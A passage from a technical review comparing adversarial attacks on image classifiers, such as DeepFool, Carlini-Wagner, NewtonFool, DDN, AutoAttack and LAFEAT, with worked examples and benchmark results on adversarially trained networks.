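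The review's distances do not show which attack made smaller changes. Its main results give an average pixel change of 0.097 for DeepFool and 0.004 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. In two later tables on defences, DeepFool's average is slightly lower than the Carlini-Wagner attack's, at 0.0018 against 0.0019 in one and 0.0014 against 0.0020 in the other.

An attack's measured performance depends on its code as well as its settings. In the AttackBench tests reported in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that APGD scored 90.9% for optimality on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in ART. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether an attack ran long enough by doubling the number of iterations, since a rise in the success rate shows that the original run was too short.

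### Images that were wrong from the start

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack within the pixel limit makes it mislabel 20 of those 80. Its robust accuracy is 60%. Dong and colleagues count success only among the images the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, which gives 20/80, or 25%. Counting every wrong label among all 100 images, including the 20 that were wrong before the attack, gives 40%. Some papers, including the DeepFool paper, count any change of label as a success.

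Thakur and colleagues do not define the "fooling ratio" they report, but it probably counts either labels that the attack changed or errors only on images that were classified correctly before the attack. After retraining on the fixed-pattern images, their TinyImageNet network mislabelled about 28% of the original images, yet the fooling ratio under a new fixed-pattern attack was 22%. If the ratio counted every wrong label, it should have been at least about 28%, because an attack is unlikely to reduce the number of errors.

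### A 2025 comparison across architectures

All these differences affect how to read the results in *Testing the limits* (2025). Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues ran ART's attacks on five undefended network architectures and measured the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The table shows the results for two of their three datasets.

| Network | MNIST accuracy | DeepFool drop | Carlini-Wagner drop | CIFAR-10 accuracy | DeepFool drop | Carlini-Wagner drop |
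|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92% | 91 | 11 | 39% | 27 | 12 |
| LeNet | 91% | 93 | 6 | 48% | 27 | 18 |
| Simple convolutional | 96% | 72 | 86 | 61% | 44 | 45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96% | 96 | 17 | 18% | 11 | 5 |
| VGG11 | 96% | 93 | 2 | 50% | 31 | 15 |

On MNIST, VGG11 lost 93 points to DeepFool and only 2 to the Carlini-Wagner attack, but Zarras and colleagues allowed DeepFool 100 iterations and the Carlini-Wagner attack only ten. DeepFool's success proves that images which fool VGG11 exist, so the Carlini-Wagner attack may have stopped before finding them. That is a simpler explanation than the one Zarras and colleagues give, which is that VGG11's depth helps it resist the attack. They averaged five runs of each test, which reduces random variation but does not lengthen the search, and they acknowledge that they did not tune the attacks for each network.

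The result tables contain no distances, so DeepFool's larger drops may have come from larger changes to the images. Zarras and colleagues say DeepFool's changes were easier to see. Their PGD attack also could not reach its limit of 0.1, because 40 steps of 0.001 can move a pixel value by at most 0.04 from the original image. The fast gradient sign method moved values by 0.2 in one step and caused larger drops than PGD on several networks.

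On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 lost 61% of its starting accuracy to DeepFool, almost the same share as VGG11's 62%. Its loss looks small in percentage points, at only 11, because the network was right only 18% of the time before the attack and could not lose more than 18 points.

Even those percentages may understate DeepFool's success, because each wrong label it happens to correct offsets a successful attack in the accuracy figure. The fully connected network mislabelled 61% of the CIFAR-10 images before the attack. If DeepFool changed every label and corrected a fifth of those errors, accuracy afterwards would be about 12%, as the table implies. The LeNet result on MNIST needs a different explanation, because accuracy cannot fall by 93 points from 91%. The same paper gives LeNet's error rate on MNIST as 6%, so the 91% is probably a mistake.

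## How the three attacks perform against adversarially trained classifiers

The evidence on adversarially trained classifiers comes mostly from later benchmarks rather than the papers that introduced the attacks. It is fairly good for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but there is very little for NewtonFool. Jang and colleagues tested NewtonFool only on undefended networks, and the main defended network Carlini and Wagner attacked was a distilled one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on adversarial images from DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, but they measured the gain in robustness mainly with DeepFool itself.

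### What the training changes for each attack

Under DeepFool's distance formula, adversarial training can move a boundary farther away by raising the current class's lead, shortening the gradient difference, or both. Suppose it halves the leads in the three-class example, to 1.5 over class 1 and 1 over class 2, and shortens the gradient differences to a fifth of their length, or 1 and 0.4. The distance to the nearest boundary then rises from 0.6 to 1.5, even though the margin falls from 2 to 1 and the probability of class 0 falls from 0.844 to 0.629. A small margin therefore doesn't indicate weakness unless the gradient is also known.

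DeepFool would still solve this linear example exactly. On a real network, it depends on the linear approximation holding over a longer distance than before. PGD training keeps the loss low throughout the allowed region, which plausibly makes the network smoother there, but the training objective doesn't require the logits to be linear.

For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the constant $c$ has to grow. In a linear classifier with a boundary at distance $d$ and a gradient difference of length $\|w\|_2$, the smallest workable value is

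$$c_{\min} = \frac{2d}{\|w\|_2}$$

This gives the earlier value of 0.24 for class 1. After the imagined training it gives 3, because $d$ has grown and $\|w\|_2$ has shrunk. A search that starts low and tries only a few values of $c$ is then more likely to fail.

In the altered example, NewtonFool's Newton formula gives an initial step length of 2.8, so the step is still capped at 0.1, which is 1% of the image's length. NewtonFool needs about 17 steps to reach the boundary instead of seven, well within the default of 100. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has a length of 27.7, so with $\eta = 0.01$ two capped steps in one direction exceed RobustBench's L2 limit of 0.5. Lower confidence may help NewtonFool, because the softmax probabilities are then less likely to round to 0 and 1 and leave the attack without a gradient.

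Researchers have measured the longer distances and the larger values of $c$. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) recorded the best $c$ that the Carlini-Wagner attack found for each MNIST image. The values ran from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, and attacks on adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. The effects on NewtonFool are inferred from its formula, and the evidence on linearisation is indirect.

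### PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin

The "CW" result that Mądry and colleagues report for their adversarially trained networks is easy to misread because it comes from PGD, with the cross-entropy loss replaced by the difference between logits that Carlini and Wagner had used as a penalty. This version limits how much each pixel can change and has no distance term or search over $c$, so its result can't be used to measure how far the original attack would have had to move an image.

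Their CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on ordinary images. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 45.8% after 20 steps of standard PGD and 46.8% after 30 steps of PGD using the logit difference as the loss. The choice of loss made little difference here. It matters most when a network is so confident that the softmax function flattens the gradient, and adversarial training probably makes such confidence rarer.

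### DeepFool at a limit of 8/255

Dong and colleagues ran the L-infinity form of DeepFool, with up to 100 passes, on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. One was trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and the other with TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and the altered image. For comparison, they tested an undefended network and ran two other attacks, the one-step fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. They used the iterative version in place of PGD because the two usually give similar results. Each entry shows the median distance and the accuracy left at 8/255 (about 0.031).

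| | Undefended | PGD-trained | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 92.6% | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.005, 21.6% | 0.039, 56.0% | 0.047, 60.9% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.002, 0.0% | 0.030, 48.3% | 0.037, 56.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.003, 0.0% | 0.040, 56.5% | 0.047, 60.6% |

The median change DeepFool needed to fool the PGD-trained network was about 13 times its median for the undefended one. This ratio is rough because the undefended network's median, 0.003, is rounded and the two networks have different architectures. Part of the increase comes from DeepFool's own weakness, since the iterative gradient sign method needed a change of only 0.030, which makes DeepFool's median a third larger than necessary. Testing with DeepFool alone would have put the network's robust accuracy at 56.5%, when it was at most 48.3%.

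More surprisingly, DeepFool did no better on these two networks than the fast gradient sign method, which computes a single gradient, although it did much better on the undefended network. Dong and colleagues helped the fast gradient sign method by searching for the smallest step that worked on each image. Still, if a network is close to linear around an image, the first gradient already gives nearly the right change, and DeepFool's later passes add little. The iterative method's clear lead shows that the networks were not linear all the way to the boundary. The iterative method keeps adjusting the direction of the change within each limit it tries, whereas DeepFool returns the first image that changes the label.

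Under the gradient attacks, TRADES kept more accuracy than PGD training at a limit of 0.05 and less at 0.15.

DeepFool did better against one other defence, a network trained with a provable bound on the worst-case loss, for a limit of 2/255, instead of with adversarial examples. At 8/255, DeepFool reduced the network's accuracy to 32.9%, slightly below the 34.3% left by the iterative gradient sign method. Such training favours networks whose behaviour is easy to bound, and these may also be easy to approximate with straight lines.

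Dong and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack only with the L2 distance, and for their curves of accuracy against limit they allowed it 100 iterations, far fewer than the usual thousands. They concluded that PGD-trained networks were the most robust of the 16 they tested, and that networks trained for the L-infinity distance also gained robustness in L2. These conclusions may well be right, but such a short attack can easily overestimate the L2 distances needed to fool the networks.

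### Replacing the search over c

Rony and colleagues wanted an attack that finds short L2 changes without the Carlini-Wagner attack's long search. Their attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), treats the direction of the change and its length separately. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, and scale it to a fixed length $\alpha$.
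2. Add it to the current change, which turns the change towards a higher loss.
3. If the current image fools the network, reduce the allowed length by a factor of $1 - \gamma$. Otherwise increase it by a factor of $1 + \gamma$.
4. Rescale the change to exactly that length, and clip the pixel values to the valid range.

DDN returns the smallest change it found that fools the network. The size of the gradient has no effect because the first step rescales it. DDN also has no constant $c$ to find.

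In the original three-class example, with a starting length of 1, $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the first step increases the length to 1.05 because the original image doesn't fool the classifier. The altered image does, so the length then shrinks by 5% a step and reaches 0.629 on the eleventh. The twelfth step reduces it to 0.597, just short of the boundary at 0.6, so the thirteenth increases it to 0.627. An increase and a decrease together multiply the length by $1 - \gamma^2$, or 0.9975, so the successful changes keep getting slightly shorter and come within 1% of the minimum after about 40 steps.

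Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the Carlini-Wagner attack on a standard Inception v3 network without adversarial training. DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in less than 10 minutes, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours, more than 210 times as long. The untargeted DDN attack also gave better results.

DDN's speed made it practical to train networks on the adversarial images it generates. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to an L2 distance of 0.5, the DDN-trained network kept 67.6% accuracy and Mądry and colleagues' network kept 56.1%. On MNIST, with a limit of 1.5, the figures were 87.2% and 67.3%. The comparison favours DDN because Mądry and colleagues trained their networks for L-infinity limits. Still, 56.1% is high for a network tested on a distance measure it wasn't trained for.

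The MNIST figure of 67.3% for PGD training is probably too high. Brendel and colleagues found a median L2 distance of 1.15 for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, so an attack should succeed on about half of the images well within a limit of 1.5. Rony and colleagues may have used a different copy of the network, but the gap still suggests that L2 attacks that work well elsewhere can miss adversarial examples on this kind of network.

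### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on computation. It includes DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack but not NewtonFool. All attacks run untargeted, mostly with their default settings.

AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which it counts with a wrapper around the network. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example found during the run, because some implementations return only their last image. Attacks such as PGD work within a fixed perturbation limit, so AttackBench searches for the smallest limit at which they succeed. The search starts from an L2 limit of 1 or an L-infinity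 limit of 1/255, doubles or halves it until it has found one limit where the attack succeeds and one where it fails, and then narrows the interval between them, using ten runs in all.

As a formula, the optimality score compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against distance. Let $\rho$ be the accuracy without attack, and let $\epsilon_0$ be the distance at which the best results of all the attacks together leave no image correctly classified. With $A$ for the area up to $\epsilon_0$,

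$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

The areas are easier to read as averages. Count every failure, and every distance above $\epsilon_0$, as $\epsilon_0$, and let $m$ be an attack's mean distance over the images that the network classified correctly at first. Then the formula becomes

$$\xi = \frac{\epsilon_0 - m_{\text{attack}}}{\epsilon_0 - m_{\text{best}}}$$

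For the invented attacks A and B from the discussion of success rates, the shorter of the two distances on each image averages 0.35, and $\epsilon_0$ is the largest of these shorter distances, 0.9. After capping, A's mean distance is 0.43 and B's is 0.57, so A scores 85% and B scores 60%.

If both attacks had needed a distance of 2.0 on image 10, A's score would rise to 91% and B's to 86%, even though B would have done worse on that image and no better on any other. A single hard image can raise every attack's score. The measure is sound for comparing attacks on the same network, but a change in one attack's score between two networks may have little to do with the attack.

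### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on AttackBench's robust models

Two of the five CIFAR-10 networks are adversarially trained. One uses confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which teaches the network to be less certain the further an image is from the original. The other adds images from an image generator to its training data. The table gives their optimality scores beside those of the undefended network, with the attack's success rate in brackets where it was below 99%. FAB is a minimal-perturbation attack by Croce and Hein. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD, and here it targets several wrong classes in turn.

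| Attack and library | Undefended | Confidence-calibrated | Extra generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 | 27.1 | 50.0 |
| L2, DeepFool, ART | 47.9 (78%) | 19.8 (81%) | 48.1 (95%) |
| L2, Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| L2, Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8 | 77.0 | 94.4 |
| L2, Carlini-Wagner, ART | 84.8 | 88.6 | 68.8 (61%) |
| L2, Carlini-Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 44.8 | 84.4 (73%) |
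| L2, FAB, AdvLib | 96.9 | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| L2, DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.6 |
| L-infinity, DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.0 | 27.0 | 59.7 |
| L-infinity, Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 61.0 | 0.6 | 94.9 |
| L-infinity, Carlini-Wagner, ART | 42.3 | 61.7 | 81.1 (90%) |
| L-infinity, FAB, AdvLib | 97.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| L-infinity, targeted APGD, original code | 99.5 | 96.2 | 99.8 |

For the L2 distance, a good implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack performs nearly as well as the best attack on both adversarially trained networks, even with its search cut to fit the limit. On the network trained with generated images, CleverHans's version scored 95.5%, and the best attack scored 98.4%. The overall ranking averages all five networks, so the L2 attack's low place in it understates how well the attack does on these two.

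The choice of library affects the results more than the training does, though. ART's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the undefended network on almost every image, but it fooled the network trained with generated images on only 61%. This is partly because ART computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which uses more backward passes per step. On the trained network, it made only 476 forward passes before reaching the limit, compared with 1,000 for CleverHans. That was enough to reach a nearby decision boundary but not a distant one, so testing ART's attack on an undefended network first would not have revealed the problem.

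DeepFool has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Foolbox's version changed the label of every image on all three networks, and on the network with generated images it took about a fourteenth as long as the same library's Carlini-Wagner attack. But its changes were far from the shortest. In L-infinity it again did no better than the fast gradient sign method on that network (59.7% against 60.3%), although it did better on the undefended one (67.0% against 56.2%). Dong and colleagues found the same pattern with other networks and other code, so an error in one implementation is unlikely to be the cause.

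DeepFool's original code averaged four forward passes per image on the undefended network and three on the one trained with generated images. It crossed the boundary in no more steps than before, even though networks trained this way generally have boundaries farther away. This indirect evidence suggests that the straight-line approximation holds over a longer distance, at least well enough to find some boundary. The evidence is weak because the counts are rounded averages.

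Comparing DeepFool with FAB helps to separate DeepFool's faults, because FAB also approximates the nearest boundary as flat at each step. Unlike DeepFool, FAB accounts for the valid pixel range when it projects onto that boundary, pulls each new image back towards the original, and continues after the label changes. On the network with generated images, FAB scored 95.6% in L2 and 98.4% in L-infinity, against DeepFool's 50.0% and 59.7%. Linearisation therefore can't be DeepFool's main problem, and stopping at the first new label lowers its scores much more.

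The repair can take as little as one more linearisation, as the curved boundary from the DeepFool section shows. With a lead of $3 - 5s - 2s^2$, DeepFool steps to 0.6 and stops, although the boundary is at 0.5. The lead at 0.6 is −0.72 and its slope is −7.4. A second linearisation from there puts the boundary at $0.6 - 0.72/7.4 = 0.503$, which removes almost all of the excess.

Some attacks did much worse on the confidence-calibrated network. DeepFool scored 27% in both distances, and AdvLib's L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 0.6% even though it changed the label of every image. Training the network to be unsure away from the original image probably makes the logits nearly equal there. The differences between their gradients could then be tiny, and a step that divides by the length of those differences could be far too long. Cinà and colleagues don't examine the cause.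 The network's designers also meant it to reject images it has low confidence in, but AttackBench doesn't include that option.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the scores. First, TorchAttacks' version of APGD made no backward passes on the network trained with generated images and "succeeded" on only 7.6% of the images it attacked, presumably the ones the network already mislabelled. By the formula, such an attack should score zero, but the published L2 table gives it 70.9%. Until someone explains that, scores for implementations that often fail, including ART's 68.8%, are doubtful. Second, some of the benchmark's researchers also invented attacks that did well in it, including Rony, whose DDN came first in L2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, the code and the method are public, and DDN leads the best Carlini-Wagner version by only one to three points on the two robust CIFAR-10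 networks.

### NewtonFool

Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019), in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, ran DeepFool and NewtonFool from the ART library, but only on networks without a defence. The paper also studies several defences, none of which is adversarial training with PGD. It measures how these defences change a network's response to unfamiliar classes and doesn't attack the defended networks.

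The paper never defines "adversarial accuracy", the heading of its main results column, but the term almost certainly means the share of attacks that succeed. PGD with a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale gives 95% for an undefended VGG-16, and such a network would not still classify 95% of the images correctly. The table below uses this interpretation for six of the CIFAR-10 networks. It also divides the average L2 distances by 255, assuming the paper measures them on the same pixel scale as PGD's limit.

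| Network | PGD success | DeepFool success, distance | NewtonFool success, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 89% | 32%, 0.52 | 84%, 0.19 |
| ResNet | 55% | 59%, 1.80 | 54%, 0.20 |
| DenseNet | 52% | 61%, 1.87 | 51%, 0.21 |
| WideResNet | 89% | 60%, 2.40 | 83%, 0.25 |
| VGG-16 | 95% | 65%, 2.56 | 92%, 0.30 |
| CapsNet | 84% | 87%, 1.01 | 90%, 6.59 |

NewtonFool made much smaller changes than DeepFool on every model except CapsNet, an unusual architecture that groups its units into "capsules". This gap reflects the weakness of ART's DeepFool more than the strength of NewtonFool. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median of 0.26 for DeepFool on an undefended WideResNet, about a ninth of the average here, and AttackBench also found ART's version weaker than Foolbox's. Most of NewtonFool's averages are close to the length of one capped step, which is somewhat under 0.3 for a typical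 CIFAR-10 image ($\eta$ = 0.01 times an image length of somewhat under 30). Many images may have needed only part of a step.

The low success rates are odd, given that NewtonFool has no limit on the total change. On ResNet and DenseNet, it succeeded at almost the same rate as PGD and the fast gradient sign method. Dong and colleagues' undefended ResNet-56 lost all its accuracy to the iterative gradient sign method at the same limit. One possible explanation is that Kotyan and colleagues' networks were so confident that the softmax gradients rounded to zero for nearly half of the images, which would have made all three attacks fail on those images. This is a guess, because their paper doesn't report the gradients.

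If the guess is right, NewtonFool could succeed on a larger share of images against an adversarially trained ResNet than against an ordinary one, because it would have a gradient to follow. The changes to the images would be larger, though, and a success rate reported without distances would make the defence look harmful. Testing this would take little effort, since both ART and Foolbox include the attack. But these experiments include no measured distance for NewtonFool on an adversarially trained network, so it is unknown how it compares there with DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack.

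### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For a claim about robustness within a pixel limit, the usual test is now AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020 and RobustBench uses for its ranking. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that an evaluator doesn't have to tune them:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss
- APGD aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss based on differences between logits
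- FAB, also aimed at specific wrong classes
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail to change its label within the limit. This applies the per-image minimum recommended by Carlini and colleagues to a small, fixed set of attacks.

The second attack inherits its loss from Carlini and Wagner, with one addition. In the simpler untargeted form, the difference of logits ratio is

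$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the Carlini-Wagner margin. For logits of 3, 0 and 1, the loss is −2/3. If all three are 100 times as large, the margin grows from 2 to 200 but the loss is still −2/3, so a developer can't weaken the attack just by scaling up the logits, as defensive distillation did to attacks on the softmax probabilities.

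From DeepFool, AutoAttack takes the repeated linearisation of the boundary, by way of FAB. None of its parts descends from NewtonFool.

AttackBench's results show why running a pool of attacks is safer than running only the strongest one. Targeted APGD scored 99.8% in L-infinity on the network trained with generated images, so FAB could add very little there. But on the confidence-calibrated network, FAB scored 98.4% and targeted APGD 96.2%. On a fifth network, which has masked gradients and isn't adversarially trained, FAB scored about 1% in both distances and APGD over 90%. DeepFool also scored about 1% on that network, even though Foolbox's L2 version changed the label of every image.

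## Attacks on internal features within the same pixel limit

DeepFool, NewtonFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD all work from a network's final scores. To compute those scores, each hidden layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called activations or features. An attacker with white-box access can instead compute the loss at a hidden layer. This is a feature-level attack, though it still changes only pixel values and keeps those changes within the same limit.

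An attack on internal features that uses the same pixel limit as PGD can be compared with it directly on the same network and images. Whichever leaves the lower robust accuracy is the stronger attack in that test. Feature attacks of this kind don't minimize the change to the image, so they give no distances to compare with those from DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Hidden layers are worth attacking because a defence may flatten the final loss around an image without making the earlier layers equally stable. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) attacked the hidden layers of seven defences reported to be highly robust to PGD. They attached a classifier to one hidden block of layers and ran PGD on that classifier's loss alone. The resulting images often fooled the whole network too, even when the block was early in the network.

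### From a hidden layer to a pixel change

LAFEAT, the full attack, combines the hidden layer with the final scores. It works as follows:

1. Attach a small classifier to every hidden block. It averages each of the block's feature maps over the whole picture and computes one logit per class as a weighted sum of the averages. Train these classifiers on the training images, with the network's own weights frozen.
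2. Attack with each hidden block in turn, giving it the same weight as the output, and keep the most effective block. In most of the defended networks this was the last block but one, so an attacker can usually skip the search.
3. At each iteration, compute the output's logits and the hidden classifier's logits for the current image. Stop if the output is already wrong.
4. Combine the two sets of logits, compute the cross-entropy loss of the result, and take its gradient with respect to the pixels.
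5. Move the image in the direction of the gradient's signs and return it to the allowed region.

For the combination, let $\sigma$ be the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. LAFEAT divides each set of logits by its own $\sigma$ and mixes them with a weight $\beta$ for the hidden layer:

$$\hat z = (1-\beta)\,\frac{z^{\text{out}}}{\sigma^{\text{out}}} + \beta\,\frac{z^{\text{hid}}}{\sigma^{\text{hid}}}$$

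The printed algorithm swaps the two weights, but the paper's other formula and its plots use this order. If the hidden classifier already gives a wrong label, the attack sets $\beta$ to zero for that iteration and concentrates on the output.

In the three-class example, the output logits are 3, 0 and 1. Suppose the hidden classifier's logits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Dividing each set by its margin, 2 for the output and 0.2 for the hidden layer, gives 1.5, 0 and 0.5 for the output and 3, 2 and 0 for the hidden layer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the mixture is 2.25, 1 and 0.25. The strongest rival is class 1, whose boundary was the nearest in that example, whereas the output alone ranks class 2 higher. Without the rescaling, the hidden classifier's small logits would have had much less influence.

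The rescaling cancels the effect of very large logits, as the division does in the difference of logits ratio. The attacker has to treat $\sigma$ as a constant when computing the gradient, which the paper doesn't mention. With only two classes, the rescaled gap is always one, so differentiating through $\sigma$ would give a gradient of zero.

The update uses a step size that shrinks steadily, $\alpha_i = 2\epsilon(1 - i/I)$ at iteration $i$ of $I$, and a running position $\mu$ that takes the plain signed steps:

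$$\mu_{i+1} = \Pi\left(\mu_i + \alpha_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\left(x_i + 0.75\,(\mu_{i+1} - x_i) + 0.25\,(x_i - x_{i-1})\right)$$

The image moves three quarters of the way to the running position and repeats a quarter of its previous movement. With a pixel limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the first step size is 16, enough to move a pixel value across its whole allowed interval. The step size falls to 8 halfway through the run. The attacker repeats the whole run on images that the classifier still labels correctly, first with other values of $\beta$ and then with each wrong class as a target.

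### How much the hidden layer adds

Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT on 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the robust accuracy of five of them, in per cent, at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES). The AutoAttack figures come from its public results page of November 2020. AutoAttack needs at most 8,300 forward passes per image, compared with at most 6,000 for the short version of LAFEAT and 100,000 for the long version.

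| Training of the network | No attack | PGD | FAB | AutoAttack | LAFEAT, short | LAFEAT, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.03 | 52.32 | 50.67 | 49.21 | 49.11 | 49.09 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.50 | 53.96 | 53.08 | 52.98 | 52.94 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 62.17 | 60.85 | 59.53 | 59.42 | 59.37 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 69.01 | 43.42 | 36.64 | 36.02 | 35.94 |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 93.29 | 78.68 | 19.14 | 13.42 | 11.16 | 11.09 |

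LAFEAT lowered accuracy the most on every network, but usually by a small margin. On twelve of the 20 networks, including the first three in the table, its long version beat AutoAttack by 0.10 to 0.22 percentage points, or 10 to 22 of the 10,000 test images. On the other eight, the margin was 0.25 to 2.33 points. Those eight include the defences that looked far stronger under PGD than they were, such as feature scattering, which makes its training images by pushing their features away from those of the originals.

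Part of even this small gain comes from changes unrelated to hidden layers. LAFEAT attacks every wrong class in turn, and Croce and colleagues note that adding a multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack is sometimes enough to lower robust accuracy slightly. Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of the hidden layer on a network they had trained with PGD. The network's accuracy was 47.06% under ordinary PGD, 41.21% under LAFEAT without the hidden layer, and 41.05% under LAFEAT with it. The new loss, the step sizes and the other refinements therefore lowered accuracy by almost 6 percentage points, and using the hidden layer lowered it by another 0.16.

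The hidden layer looked more useful in a larger test on 14 defences. Without it, LAFEAT's other three tactics beat AutoAttack on nine of the 14, and with it, they did so on all 14. Yu and colleagues also found that, averaged over these defences, adding the hidden layer always lowered accuracy more than adding any other single tactic. But PGD overstated the robustness of half of these defences by 19 points or more, and those probably dominate the average. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the 0.16-point figure is the better guide.

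LAFEAT's speed is a stronger argument for it. On the TRADES network, it needed about 15 iterations to match the result of ten 100-iteration runs of APGD with the difference of logits ratio loss. On the network trained with unlabelled images, it needed about 25. Again, the two attacks differ in more than the use of the hidden layer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speed comes from using it.

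The paper describes DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack but includes neither in its tests, and it doesn't mention NewtonFool. FAB is the attack in the comparison most closely related to DeepFool. It left the first three networks in the table with accuracy 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than the long version of LAFEAT did.

### A weak layer inside a robust network

An earlier study had looked for the weakness in the hidden layers themselves. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, cut a PGD-trained network in two at layer $i$:

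$$f(x) = g_i(h_i(x))$$

Here $h_i$ turns the image into the activations of layer $i$, and $g_i$ turns those activations into logits. They then attacked $g_i$ as if it were a complete classifier, using PGD to change the activations directly and leaving the image alone. For this they needed a limit on the size of the change. They set it in proportion to the largest change in any single activation that adversarial images cause at that layer, averaged over the test set:

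$$\epsilon_i \propto \operatorname{mean}_x \|h_i(x) - h_i(x_{\text{adv}})\|_\infty$$

The later parts of adversarially trained networks were less accurate under this attack than the whole networks were under PGD on the pixels. This weakness generally grew with depth, then shrank in the last few layers.

An image within the pixel limit may still be unable to exploit the weakness. Suppose an image has two pixel values, each of which may change by 0.1, and a hidden layer computes their sum and their difference. Each of these activations can change by up to 0.2, so an attacker who follows the recipe above might allow 0.2 for both. But no allowed image changes both by 0.2, because changing the sum that much requires moving both pixels by 0.1 in the same direction, which leaves the difference unchanged. If the true class's lead is 0.3 plus the changes in the two activations, lowering both by 0.2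 would reduce the lead to −0.1 and make the label wrong. The two activations add up to twice the first pixel value, so an allowed image can lower the lead by at most 0.2, to 0.1, and the label stays correct.

Kumari and colleagues acknowledge part of this. If both parts of a network respond only mildly to small changes, the whole network does too. But the network can be robust without both parts being robust, because the earlier layers may never produce the activations that the later layers mishandle.

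Kumari and colleagues built a latent attack to test whether a weakness in a hidden layer leads to a better attack on the pixels. It first runs PGD on the activations of the chosen layer to find a nearby set that $g_i$ misclassifies. Then it changes the pixels, within their limit, to bring the image's real activations as close as possible to that set. It repeats both searches from the new image.

The latent attack's results were nearly the same as PGD's. On CIFAR-10, the latent attack left 47.46% accuracy and ten-step PGD left 47.41%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%. The latent attack did better on MNIST, where it lowered accuracy to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for 100-step PGD. The latent attack's figures are for the best layer on each dataset, and ten steps is a short run for PGD on CIFAR. After the CIFAR-10 network had some further adversarial training, using 100 steps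 of PGD instead of ten lowered its accuracy by another 0.9 points, which is more than the difference between the two attacks on either CIFAR dataset.

The latent attack also worked best on the first or second layer tested, close to the pixels, although deeper layers were generally weaker. This fits the two-pixel example, because an attacker who can only change the image has less control over the activations of deeper layers. Kumari and colleagues compared their attack only with PGD and did not test DeepFool, NewtonFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack.

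Their other proposal, latent adversarial training, looked more successful. The developer takes a PGD-trained network and fine-tunes it for a few epochs on two losses, one for adversarial images and one for adversarial activations at a chosen layer. On CIFAR-10, two epochs raised accuracy under 100-step PGD to 53.04%, while two more epochs of ordinary adversarial training gave 46.19%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly, from 87.25% before the fine-tuning to 87.80%. Replacing the adversarial activations with random noise produced no such gain.

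Running PGD for more steps is not enough to confirm a gain of this kind, because the training may have made the loss harder for PGD to maximize. *ProFeAT* (2024), a paper on another robust training method, advises against comparing defences by their accuracy under 20-step PGD for this reason. Kumari and colleagues did run some attacks that don't use the network's gradients, and the fine-tuned network was more robust to those too. But Yu and colleagues later trained a network's hidden classifiers adversarially along with its output, and found an improvement of only 0.2 to 0.3 points under LAFEAT. Yu and colleagues perturbed pixels during training, while Kumari and colleagues also perturbed activations, so the later result casts doubt on the 7-point gain but doesn't refute it.

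### Disrupting features without a classification loss

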